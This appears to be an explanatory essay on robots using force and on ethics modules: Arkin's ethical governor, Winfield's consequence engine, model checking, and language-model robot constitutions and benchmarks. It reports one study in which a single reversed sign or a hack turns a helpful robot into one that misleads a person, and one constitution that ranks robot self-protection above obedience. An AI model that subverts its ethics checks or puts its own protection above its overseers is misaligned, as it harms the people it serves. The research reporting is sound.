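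An accident in the Chinese city of Urumqi a few weeks earlier may be a better example of the danger, although the account is second-hand. TSN, a Ukrainian news outlet that drew on the Daily Mail, reports that a humanoid was giving a martial-arts show in a botanical garden when its spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach. The robot wobbled, recovered its balance and carried on. It hurt the boy simply because he was within range of the kick, without having to mistake him for an attacker.

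### Protecting a robot without force

People have attacked robots. Cooney and colleagues mention HitchBOT, a robot that relied on strangers to carry it across the United States until vandals destroyed it, and a man in Moscow who beat a robot with a baseball bat while it pleaded for help. Children who were not with their parents have obstructed and kicked a robot called Robovie.

Brščić and colleagues studied how a robot can protect itself from children by changing its route. Cooney and colleagues report that suitable path planning reduced the risk of an attack. This approach avoids force and demands much less of the robot's sensors than fighting back does. The software has to estimate where trouble is likely, but not decide whether a particular child is attacking. If it is wrong, the robot makes an unnecessary detour.

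Leaving early probably helps a robot protect itself. According to Cooney and colleagues, a study by Yamada and colleagues found that children's attacks on robots escalated as the children copied and encouraged one another. If a robot waits for the first hard kick before leaving, a group may already have formed around it.

Avoidance does not help a cornered robot, and a care robot cannot leave its patient. A robot that keeps away from children may also avoid those who want its help, which would defeat the purpose of a museum guide robot.

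When a robot cannot get away, not reacting may help. Tan and colleagues found that people felt more impelled to help an abused robot when it did not react than when it reacted emotionally. Bartneck and Keijsers found that people considered it more acceptable for a human to fight back than for a robot to do so. Cooney and colleagues, who report both results in their review, suggest that a robot in a busy place might lose bystanders' sympathy by hitting back. In an empty street, no bystanders can help and the robot may end up broken, but its owner can repair or replace it.

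### Robots that defend a person

Cooney and colleagues define "robot self-defence" as a robot's use of force to protect "a person in the robot's care" from an attacker who poses an immediate physical danger, when there is no safe way to retreat. They exclude robots that defend only themselves, because robots are replaceable and, in their view, danger to people is more important.

The condition about retreat is stricter than the law in most American states. It also requires the robot to judge whether the person can retreat safely, and a retreat that is safe for a healthy adult may be impossible for a patient with a broken hip. The phrase "in the robot's care" is less clear. A nursing robot has an obvious patient, but the researchers also consider cars, cleaning robots and other machines whose main work is unrelated to security. A cleaning robot that sees a stranger under attack in a car park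 would fall outside the definition if "care" requires an earlier relationship.

The researchers illustrate the idea with a fictional attack in 2044. A self-driving car blocks a man with a knife and sounds an alarm. When he catches his victim, a humanoid caretaker from her building pushes him back. It acts by itself at first, then the police take control remotely. This arrangement uses automation when seconds matter and brings in human judgement as soon as possible, but the robot has already chosen whom to push by the time the police take over. The researchers thought such a scenario was probably not close.

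### What the surveys measured

In *Robot Self-defense* (2022), Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues first explored public reactions to robots using force in defence, asking people in Japan about short animations that varied the kind of defender and the amount of force. Cooney and colleagues extended this work to the United States in 2023 using the same animations, so the second study is not an independent check on the first.

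The 2023 survey covered 304 people in Japan and 307 in the United States. The researchers removed incomplete answers and those that gave the same rating throughout, which left 299 people in Japan and 249 in the United States. Each person watched eight animations, each eight seconds long, in random order. In each, an attacker on the left attacks a victim on the right, and a defender arrives to stop the attack. People then rated how much they agreed that they could accept the defender's actions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

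| Attacker | Defender | Country that accepted the defence more |
|---|---|---|
| Human, pushing | Human, pushing | United States |
| Human, pushing | Humanoid robot, pushing | United States |
| Human, pushing | Self-driving car, pushing | United States |
| Humanoid robot, pushing | Human, pushing | No significant difference |
| Humanoid robot, pushing | Humanoid robot, pushing | No significant difference |
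| Human, lethal force | Humanoid robot, lethal force | United States |
| Human, lethal force | Humanoid robot, pushing | Japan |
| Human, lethal force | Humanoid robot, disarming | Japan |

In both countries, people were most willing to accept a robot that used non-lethal force against a lethal attack, and least willing to accept the car and the robot that used lethal force. The average rating fell below neutral only for the car in Japan. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a humanoid robot in the pushing case, while the Americans showed no significant preference.

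The kind of defence shown affected viewers' judgements much more than whether they were Japanese or American. The researchers measured effect sizes with partial eta squared, which is the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It was 0.170 for the choice of animation, a substantial effect, and 0.073 for the interaction between country and animation, which is the extent to which the animation's effect differed between the two countries. For country alone it was only 0.007, and the effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.056).

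The differences between the countries may come from who was sampled rather than from culture. About 69% of the original American sample were men, compared with 48% of the Japanese sample, and the researchers note that men tend to be more favourable to guns and the use of force. The Americans were also six years younger on average and came from an online platform for paid tasks, while the Japanese participants came through a recruitment agency. Removing people who gave the same rating throughout excludes careless answers, but it may also exclude pacifists who sincerely rejected all eight defences.

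No animation showed a human defender using lethal force, so the low rating for the robot that did could mean that people object to robots killing or that they object to anyone killing. A ninth animation, with a human killing the attacker, could have helped to separate these explanations.

### Why acceptance does not identify the attacker

Viewers of the animations saw who started the attack and saw the defender intervene against that person. Their ratings measure whether they would accept a correct intervention, but not whether a robot could identify the attacker.

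A robot may arrive halfway through a fight and find a woman with a knife standing over a man on the ground. She may have stabbed him, or she may have taken the knife from him. Cooney and colleagues add that a robot must distinguish real attacks from jokes and play-fighting, and that an attacker may pretend to stop and then start again. Criminals might also fake an attack to make the robot hurt someone. A victim of domestic violence may reject the robot's help because she fears what will happen later.

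Restraining the wrong person can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the victim has a 30% chance of serious injury if the robot does nothing, 5% if it restrains the attacker and 70% if it restrains her by mistake (invented figures). If the robot identifies the attacker correctly with probability *q*, her risk after an intervention is 0.05*q* + 0.70(1 − *q*). Intervening lowers her risk only if *q* is above about 0.62. A robot that guessed at random between the two people would raise her risk to 37.5%.

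The robot could also sound a siren and push in between the two people without needing to know who started the fight. If this cuts the victim's risk to 20%, restraining somebody is better only when *q* is above about 0.77. A robot with poor recognition can therefore still be useful if its designer limits it to actions that treat both people alike. But separating them is not always possible, and Cooney and colleagues are most concerned with cases where the attacker and victim are already pressed together.

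Bystanders may not correct the robot's mistake. Cooney and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which people in a simulated emergency followed the advice of a robot that had malfunctioned in front of them. If a robot pins the wrong person to the ground, onlookers might assume it has detected something they missed and help it.

The researchers conclude that a robot should use force only if this is likely to cause less harm than standing by, and if the robot is confident enough in both its recognition and its physical abilities. They do not claim that their survey shows a robot can identify the attacker. A badly designed classifier can be very confident and wrong, so somebody has to test that confidence against real fights, including fights in which the victim is winning.

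### Armed robots that evacuate wounded soldiers

Robots that carry wounded soldiers off a battlefield can more easily determine whom to protect, because their patient is already identified. Retter (2024) argues in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield* that these robots should carry small arms. An early example, the Battlefield Extraction Assist Robot (BEAR), can carry a soldier but needs a human operator. Retter assumes that future versions will decide without an operator when to use force.

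She starts from the Geneva Convention of 1949 on wounded and sick soldiers. It forbids attacks on the wounded and on military medical staff, but some fighters ignore the ban, so medics may carry personal weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A robot that brings in wounded soldiers does similar work and is likely to face similar attacks.

The case for defending a patient is straightforward because his life is at stake, he may be too badly hurt to defend himself, and the Convention requires others to protect him. If a human medic could lawfully shoot an attacker to save the patient, it is hard to see why the patient should lose that protection because a machine is carrying him, as long as the machine can judge the situation well enough.

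Retter extends the argument to a robot with no patient. She accepts that a robot has no life to preserve and no interest in surviving, which removes the usual reason for self-defence. But the Convention also protects medics who are not treating anybody, because they can help people later, and Article 35 similarly protects empty medical vehicles. Retter concludes that the robot may defend itself for the sake of the soldiers it could rescue in future.

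This step is much weaker. Article 35 forbids the enemy to attack an empty ambulance, but that ban does not by itself permit the ambulance to shoot. Retter acknowledges that the article does not expressly allow medical vehicles to carry weapons. Medics are allowed to defend themselves partly because of the idea that nobody can ask a person to accept being killed, which does not apply to a robot.

The argument that a robot may kill to protect itself because it will later care for wounded soldiers could justify too much. A field hospital's generator and a lorry full of bandages will also help wounded soldiers, so by the same argument an automatic gun could kill someone to save either of them.

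The robot's value depends on how many people need it and whether another robot is available. Suppose three wounded soldiers need evacuation and losing the robot would raise each one's risk of death by 20 percentage points (invented figures). Losing it would cause 0.6 additional deaths on average, fewer than the one death caused if the robot kills its attacker. With six soldiers waiting, the average would be 1.2 additional deaths. If another robot is available, the number may be close to zero. The law of war does not simply count lives in this way, but the example shows that the argument from future care depends on information that an empty robot might not have.

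A narrower rule would keep the persuasive part of Retter's argument. The robot could use lethal force to protect itself only when a known patient depends on it and there is no other way to reach him in time. Protecting the robot would then protect a particular person. In other cases, the robot could retreat, call for help or accept the damage.

Even with a patient aboard, the robot would have to recognise what kind of threat it faces. Retter explains that medics may use force against an unlawful attack, but not to resist capture or to stop enemy soldiers from checking that their work is medical. Soldiers inspecting the robot may approach with rifles raised and shout in a language that its software handles badly. If the robot shoots them, it has committed an act harmful to the enemy and may lose its legal protection, which would leave the patient worse off than if the robot had been unarmed.

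Retter would require strong evidence of an unlawful attack. A robot can survive more gunfire than a person, so it can wait until somebody shoots at it, use its loudspeaker, and try non-lethal force first. It can also place itself between the patient and the gunfire. She adds that nobody should arm these robots if they cannot be made accurate enough.

Waiting to be fired on before responding is safest when the robot is empty and only the machine is in danger, which is also when the case for lethal force is weakest. If the robot is carrying a wounded soldier, the first shot may hit him, and a rocket could destroy the robot before it can respond.

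Armies may also hesitate to buy a robot that could shoot their own troops. The Convention requires medical staff to treat enemy wounded as well as their own, so an armed robot would have to protect an enemy patient even from soldiers on its own side. Retter accepts that this may deter armies, but says it is no objection in principle, since human medics have the same duty.

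## The ethical governor, a module that can veto force

The armed evacuation robot that Retter proposes would need software to decide whether a shot is lawful before the gun fires. Ronald Arkin's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology had built a prototype of such software by 2009, called the ethical governor. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that Arkin's team usually gets credit for the first working system that reasons explicitly about ethics. The prototype controlled a simulated drone. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the design.

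### From sensor data to permission to fire

The governor takes each proposed attack through four steps:

1. The robot's recognition software labels the target, for instance as a combatant, and gives a number for how certain the label is. This number must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission. The governor then turns the data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
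2. The governor compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It compares them with a list of obligations. At least one must call for force, or the governor blocks the attack even though nothing forbids it.
4. It estimates the harm to bystanders and buildings for different weapons and release points, and looks for the least harmful way to destroy the target. If even that is too harmful for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack.

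The governor therefore permits an attack only if every prohibition is false, at least one obligation is true, and *D* ≤ *L*(*n*). Here *D* is the harm from the best option it has found, and *L*(*n*) is the harm allowed for a target whose military importance is *n*, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a target at level 1 justified no harm to bystanders, and only a target at level 5 justified a high level of harm. Arkin's team made up these limits for the demonstration.

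The third step is unusual because most safety rules permit whatever they do not forbid, so a forgotten prohibition can lead directly to an accident. With the ethical governor, a forgotten prohibition leads to an attack only if some obligation also calls for one. But the obligations come from the mission's rules of engagement, and a commander who writes a broad one, such as "engage all vehicles in the valley", removes most of this protection.

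The governor stores the laws of war separately from the mission's rules, and changing the stored laws requires a special two-key permission. An operator can also override any rule by setting it to inactive. Hyman reports that the system would send military lawyers a message for later review, which Arkin hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

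In one demonstration, the drone finds an enemy convoy in a zone where it is allowed to attack. A hospital stands to the west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The drone carries missiles and 500-pound bombs, and its control software proposes an attack.

Suppose the recognition software is 95% certain that the vehicles are an enemy convoy, and the threshold is 90%. (These two figures are invented; the rest comes from the demonstration.) The governor records that the drone has identified the target and that the target is inside the zone. There is an obligation to engage enemy convoys, and no prohibition applies.

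The governor then starts with the bomb, because the team's hypothetical data give the bomb a 90% chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 20% for a missile. It rejects any release point from which the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and finds one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. The convoy's importance is level 2, which allows a low level of harm to bystanders, so the governor permits the attack. At level 1, it would have had to spare the taxi or block the attack.

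In another demonstration, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because cemeteries count as cultural landmarks. Many people would agree with the result, but this prohibition protects the cemetery rather than the mourners, so it would not apply if the soldiers held the funeral in an open field.

### What happens when the label is wrong

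Now suppose the convoy is carrying aid workers, but the recognition software still assigns a 95% probability that it belongs to the enemy. The governor makes the same decision as before. The wrong label both creates the reason to attack and lowers the estimate of harm to bystanders, because the governor counts the aid workers as combatants.

Arkin's team acknowledged that the design depends on accurate recognition, and Dennis and Fisher point out that its demonstrations supplied the target information in advance. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists better recognition of combatants and non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

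A governor can still save people when the software that identifies targets is unreliable, but it may not make each attack more likely to be aimed at the enemy. Suppose a drone observes 100 enemy groups and 900 civilian groups, and its software labels 90 of the enemy groups and 45 of the civilian groups as the enemy (invented figures). If the drone proposes attacking all 135, a third of the proposed attacks are aimed at civilians. Suppose the governor then blocks a third of the proposals because the targets are too close to protected buildings. If such buildings are equally common near both kinds of group, 60 attacks on enemies and 30 on civilians remain. The governor has spared 15 civilian groups, but a third of the remaining attacks are still aimed at civilians.

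Raising the certainty threshold would help if the software is less certain when it is wrong, but it would not help with the aid convoy if the trucks look exactly like military ones.

### Arkin's case for a machine that can wait

Arkin's partial answer to this problem is that a robot can wait for better information. A soldier who is unsure whether a man is reaching for a gun may die if he hesitates. A robot does not need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", so its commander can sacrifice it, and it does not have to shoot before the threat is confirmed. In the governor's design, a robot that is not certain enough about a target could also use special tactics to find out more.

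Arkin adds that robots don't need fear, anger or the wish for revenge. He cites a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines in Iraq said they had mistreated non-combatants, for example by hitting them or destroying their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave better than this, though he doesn't claim they will behave perfectly.

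The survey shows how badly people can behave in war, but it contains no comparable figures for robots. It is also mainly about deliberate mistreatment. A machine without anger would not kick a prisoner, but it can still mistake one person for another, just as the Patriot computer misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile.

Arkin's argument about waiting is stronger. The Tornado case partly supports it, because a battery with nobody in or near it could have waited longer for the computer to correct its label. But as with Retter's evacuation robots, the argument works only if waiting puts nobody but the robot at risk.

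The four steps also don't require a robot to wait. If the rules of engagement oblige it to destroy anything that threatens it, the governor will treat self-protection as a reason for force. An army might well add such a rule to protect a robot that cost several million dollars.

### A robot that steps in to save someone

A governor that can only block attacks will not make a robot help anyone. Arkin told Robohub that his team had developed an "intervening" governor for health care. Dennis and Fisher write that this version monitors conversations between caregivers and people with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen a patient's face, so caregivers may miss how the patient feels. If the software detects a problem, for instance from raised voices, the robot speaks or gestures.

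Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built a robot that steps in physically. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a "consequence engine", software that simulates each of the robot's possible next actions and scores the danger to everyone involved. A score of 0 means safe, 4 a minor collision and 10 a fall into a hole. In the paper's example, a person is walking towards a hole she has not noticed.

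| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right and bump into her | 4 | 4 |

The robot chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. If all its actions are equally safe for her, it chooses one that is safe for itself. Here it turns right and bumps into her, because a small collision is less dangerous than a fall. The robot is using force to protect a person, although there is no attacker. If there were an attacker, the rule would not distinguish between his injuries and the victim's.

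The group tested the idea with small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres across. A 60-centimetre square represented the hole, and a second robot represented the person. Overhead cameras supplied the first robot with the position of everything in the arena, so the experiment did not test whether it could recognise a person or a hole by itself. Twice a second, a laptop simulated the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible actions.

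The robot saved a single "person" in every run by driving into its path, which made the "person's" own collision avoidance turn it away from the hole. The group then added a second "person" heading for the hole at the same time. *Towards an Ethical Robot* reports that the robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. A blog post with the same title (Winfield, 2014) gives the exact counts. In 33 runs, the robot saved only one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

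The robot had enough time to save one of them, but in the failed runs it set off towards one, detected the danger to the other, changed course and reached neither. The software started afresh every half second and kept no record of which rescue it had begun. Recalculating corrected earlier errors in the simulation as the robot got closer, but when the two dangers were almost equal, a tiny change in position could reverse the decision. Successful rescues depended largely on chance differences in when and where the robots started.

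Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between the two, but decided this was a question for ethicists. That seems too cautious, because a rule telling the robot to finish the rescue it had started would have saved more of them without ranking one life above another. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had described a similar solution in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equally bad options chooses at random and then sticks to its choice.

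### Checking every combination of labels

Thirty-three runs cannot cover every situation, so computer scientists have tried to prove how such a module will choose. One method is model checking, in which a program tests whether a stated property holds in every state that another program can reach. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the consequence engine in a form that a model checker could handle.

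They first tested it in a simulated grid of 25 squares that contained one robot, two people and a hole in the middle. The checker proved that the robot always reached its destination. The first person never fell into the hole, but the second fell with a probability of about 72%. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, which put the hole between it and the second person.

The researchers next removed the world and tested the engine by itself. They gave it four unnamed actions, *a*₁ to *a*₄. Each action could carry any combination of four labels: the person falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the person has a collision, and the robot has a collision. Each action therefore had 16 possible sets of labels, and the checker went through all 16⁴, or 65,536, combinations for the four actions.

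The researchers proved, for example, that the engine selects an action predicted to make the person fall into the hole only if all four available actions have that predicted result. They also proved that it selects an action predicted to make the robot fall only if every alternative is predicted to make the person or the robot fall into the hole or to involve the person in a collision.

This method is much more thorough than trials with real robots, but its scope is narrower. The proof covers how the engine chooses between labelled actions, not whether a good action exists, so the engine could pass in all 65,536 cases and still fail to save the second person on the grid. The original robots used a weighted sum of scores instead of the logical rules that the team checked, so the proof applies to the rewritten engine and not to the one those robots ran.

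### What "knows" and "unless" leave open

Dennis and colleagues also describe an earlier proof by Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster for an uncrewed aircraft. It shows that the agent, the program that chooses the aircraft's plan, never runs a plan it has identified as unethical unless it has no ethical plan. If every plan breaks some principle, the agent chooses the least unethical one.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) explains how this worked for an emergency landing. The agent had four principles, from most to least important: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, and do not damage property. It might be able to land in an empty field, on an empty road, in a field with power lines or in a field with people in it. The researchers checked its choice for every combination of available options. It would land on the road,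 for instance, only if there was no empty field.

In this result, the agent "knows" that a plan is unethical only if the plan comes with a label for a principle it breaks. Suppose the aircraft's camera misses a hiker asleep in long grass, so the plan to land there has no such label. If the aircraft lands on her, the theorem still holds because the agent did not know the plan was unethical. An aircraft with no camera could satisfy the theorem even more easily, since it would never know that there were people at a landing place.

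The agent also checks actions only against the principles on its list. If an aircraft lands across the only road out of a village during a flood, it may trap hundreds of people without breaking any of the four rules at the moment of landing. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the consequence engine, which considers one action at a time and cannot detect when a harmless move now will leave only harmful ones later. The robot on the grid had this problem when it moved to the far corner.

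The word "unless" lets the agent do something it knows is unethical when it has no better plan. This makes sense for an aircraft that is running out of fuel, because it has to come down somewhere, but a gun rarely has to be fired. If the same rule controlled a gun and the planning software offered only "shoot the man" and "shoot the woman", the agent would shoot one of them without violating the theorem. Arkin's governor instead blocks the attack when every option breaks a prohibition.

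A designer could solve this by always including "do nothing" on the list of plans and labelling its consequences accurately, but the choice would still depend on the software that draws up the list. If that software leaves out landing in the empty field, landing on the road becomes the least unethical plan on the list, and the proof does not show that a better one existed.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

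The rule can be wrong even if every label is correct. In 2024 Dennis and Fisher described a surprise from their work on smart-home software. The software followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology that allows some actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that the bad consequence must not be the means to the good one.

The researchers gave the system a scenario with a fire at night, in which it could turn on the lights and tell people to leave. People being safe was worth +10 and having the lights on was worth −1, because it used electricity, so evacuation had a total value of +9. But people needed the lights on to see their way out. The lights were therefore a bad consequence that served as the means to a good one, so the system ruled out the evacuation.

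The software had applied its rule correctly. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that showing people the rules and asking for their approval isn't enough, since few would notice that a small charge for electricity could keep a family in a burning house. They did not agree at first on how to fix the problem. By 2024 they were inclined to treat the electricity cost as a later consequence of the lights being on, so it would no longer help to cause the evacuation.

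The same condition could prevent a robot from defending a person. If the robot can save a woman only by injuring her attacker, his injury is both a bad consequence and the means of saving her. The rule would forbid even a slight injury, unless the designer gave it no negative value. A lawyer could approve each of the robot's rules separately without noticing that together they ban this kind of defence.

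Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend testing whether the software follows its rules in every case, as the model checker did, and also whether the rules give acceptable results in particular situations, such as whether the house always evacuates people during a fire. They ran the first kind of test on a governor that ranked a robot's options by Asimov's laws, using every combination of rankings for two or three options. The governor chose an option that broke the third law, which requires a robot to protect itself, only when every alternative broke the first or second. They note that this did not establish that Asimov's laws matched what the people affected would want.

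They also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could repeat the second kind of check while in use and warn people if the new values led to unacceptable choices. This would be useful in a home, where a family's preferences may change. For a robot that can use force, somebody would also have to decide in advance which results no user may choose.

### One changed line

Software that predicts which actions will protect a person can also predict which will harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with two humanoid robots. One played a person choosing between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other, an assistant, had the answer and could point to a button, walk to one or do nothing.

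The assistant simulated each action and scored where it and the person would end up. The score was *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))), where *d* is the distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away scores almost 1. The researchers then changed the line of code that decided whose score counted.

| Version | What it maximises | Person heads for the correct button | Person heads for the wrong button |
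|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's score | Does nothing | Points to the correct one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Takes the correct button and blocks her | Takes the correct button and lets her go wrong |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's score | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

Adding a minus sign was enough to make the assistant aggressive. It did harm by pointing, so a limit on contact force would not have stopped it. The demonstration was small, with three runs shown for each case, and the robot playing the person always followed the assistant's advice. A real person would probably stop trusting the assistant after losing a few times. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because helping and harming require the same predictions.

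The result applies most directly to modules that choose actions by score. A module that can only block attacks is less useful to a saboteur, because reversing it may let bad proposals through but does not produce new ones. Arkin's governor is still partly vulnerable, because its last step searches for the release point that causes the least harm. A similarly small change could make it choose the one that causes the most, although the separate limit on harm to bystanders would still apply.

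Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways such a change could happen. A dishonest manufacturer could make it for profit, a user or technician could choose the wrong setting, or a hacker could alter a whole fleet at once. They consider hacking the most serious risk, and argue that a robot with explicit ethical rules is easier to turn into a weapon because the attacker has to change only a few lines. The model checker would reveal a reversed sign only if somebody reran it on the software installed in the robot.

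Vanderelst and Winfield became more pessimistic as they developed this argument. An earlier version, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), still advocated ethical robots and called for laws to prevent their misuse. By 2018 they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong regulation.

The two versions also differ on what should happen when a robot cannot confirm with a secure server that its ethical rules are genuine. In the 2016 version, a failed check would disable the robot, while in the 2018 version it would disable only the ethical rules and leave the robot running. That may suit a driverless car in traffic, which still has its ordinary brakes and collision avoidance. An armed robot would need to lock its weapon as well, because otherwise a hacker could remove the veto by making the check fail.

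## Rules in plain language for robots run by language models

Arkin's governor could apply a rule only after a programmer had rewritten it as a logical statement. In 2009 roboticists gave this difficulty as their reason for not building Asimov's laws into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) repeat the remark and point out that the objection no longer holds, because a language model can take a list of rules, or robot constitution, in plain English.

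### From a camera image to a movement

A language model takes in text and produces text. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can describe what a robot's camera shows and propose a next step. If someone tells a kitchen robot to clear the table and the camera shows a cup on it, the model might write "pick up the cup".

Something else has to turn the language model's words into movement. This can be a fixed routine for picking things up, a person with a remote control, or a vision-language-action model, which takes images and a short instruction and produces motor commands. The camera then takes a new picture and the cycle repeats.

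Engineers can apply a constitution in several ways. The simplest is to put it in the prompt, the text that the planning model receives with each request. They can also use a critic, a separate step in which a model judges whether the proposed action breaks any of the rules. This resembles Arkin's veto, but with a language model making the judgement instead of a logical test. Or they can train the model by correcting its example answers until it tends to follow the rules without a reminder. Rules in a prompt are easy to read and change, but the only way to check what a model has learned from training is to test it.

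A constitution in the planner's prompt does not reach the action model, which moves the arm. The planner may correctly approve "hand the man his coffee", and the action model may still swing the cup into his face.

### AutoRT's office robots

An early robot constitution comes from Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), a system in which language models chose tasks for one-armed robots on wheels in order to collect training data. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four buildings.

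A vision-language model described the scene and listed objects in it. A language model with the constitution in its prompt then proposed tasks. A critic given the same rules either rejected each task or assigned it to a picking routine, a learned action model or a human operator.

The constitution began with a modified version of Asimov's laws. The team removed the clause about letting people come to harm through inaction, because the robots could do so little. It also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage a robot than the robots were to endanger people. Other rules barred tasks involving people, animals or other living things, contact with sharp or electrical objects, lifting anything heavier than a book, and jobs that need two arms.

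If a man attacked a woman with a knife, a robot with this constitution could not help her. The rules forbid tasks involving people and contact with sharp objects, so the robot could neither pull him away nor take the knife. Standing by would break no rule. These limits are sensible for clumsy office robots, but a care robot given the same rules would also be unable to intervene.

Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposed tasks and judged 31 of them unsafe or impossible for the robot. The critic rejected 17 of the 31, along with 28 tasks that were fine. The other 14 had all gone to human operators, who refused them. A harder test used scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Without the constitution, only 9 of 50 proposed tasks were safe and feasible. With the constitution in the prompt, 35 of 50 were. When the critic used it as well, 30 tasks remained, of which 25 were safe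 and feasible.

The rules made a large difference, but one task in six was still unsuitable. The team also used other safeguards. Each robot had an emergency stop button and stopped if the force on a joint passed a threshold. A person kept all the robots in sight unless barriers closed off the area, and staff removed dangerous objects from the rooms.

### The ASIMOV benchmarks

AutoRT's rules were short because people wrote them by hand, and a home contains far more dangers than anyone would think to list. Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to test models on such dangers. They took images from videos of ordinary homes and offices and had a model suggest a risky addition, such as a chainsaw or a small child. An image generator added it to the scene, and the model wrote instructions for a robot there. The right answer often depends on the robot's job. For example, picking up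 the chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. Other questions came from hospital injury reports. One of these questions is about a school custodian who leaves a freshly mopped hallway without putting up a warning sign.

People voted on which instructions were undesirable, and a model using the best constitution agreed with them 84.3% of the time. A model had generated that constitution, and it did better than any written by people. The team still does not recommend a single constitution for all robots, because laws and customs differ.

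*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (September 2025) introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which added video and tested whether models respect the limits of a particular robot's body, such as its reach or the force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, every leading model in the test broke these limits at least 30% of the time when it had to combine them with physics and images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which now have successors.

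Bigger models may not solve this by themselves. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) concludes from the benchmark that models need specific training on physical situations. The benchmark's developers gave models extra training in reasoning in writing about a robot's limits before answering, which produced the best results on the tests of those limits, according to their project page, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*. People can read this reasoning, but it is not evidence of what the arm will do next.

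Google DeepMind has since built these tests into its robot models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of safety, from reasoning about everyday hazards before acting to triggering a separate collision-avoidance system. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a blog post by the software company Labellerr, reports that the April 2026 model improved on the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on written injury scenarios and 10% on video ones.

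On 30 July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, in which a reasoning model called ER 2 gives instructions to a vision-language-action model. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model, in this supervising role, refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Google DeepMind, 2026). The company reports significant gains in following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. *ARC* objects that the benchmark does not certify a whole robot or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The objection is fair, although it also helps the paper's case for its own proposal, which is meant to fill those gaps.

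### How SciFi-Benchmark scored its constitutions

*SciFi-Benchmark*, which shares three authors with ASIMOV, also draws on fiction, because fiction contains many more robots facing moral problems than hospital records do. It used a language model to list 824 films, television programmes, novels and science books, and to recall moments when a robot or AI made an important decision. For each moment, the model described the situation without the characters' names, recorded the original decision and generated better and worse alternatives. It also wrote rules that would have prevented the bad decisions. This produced 9,056 questions, 53,384 possible answers and more than 13,000 rules.

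The model worked from memory, so it got some plots wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet attacks humanity to save the planet, but in the film it does so to protect itself. The researchers argue that an altered plot can still test judgement. They also acknowledge the more serious problem that a model may do well because the stories were in its training data.

The evaluation used 51 questions, with 264 answers, from six works. Three people labelled the answers as desirable or undesirable. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed, which leaves out many of the hard cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, then judged each answer. Its "alignment" is the percentage of its judgements that matched the people's labels.

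| Source of the judgement | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Decisions in the original stories | 21.2% |
| Random guessing | 52.4% |
| Gemini, no constitution | 79.4% |
| Gemini, told to do what is best for humanity | 91.0% |
| Gemini, Asimov's three laws | 91.0% |
| Gemini, 128 generated rules, amended five times | 93.7% |
| Gemini, Asimov's three laws, amended once | 95.8% |

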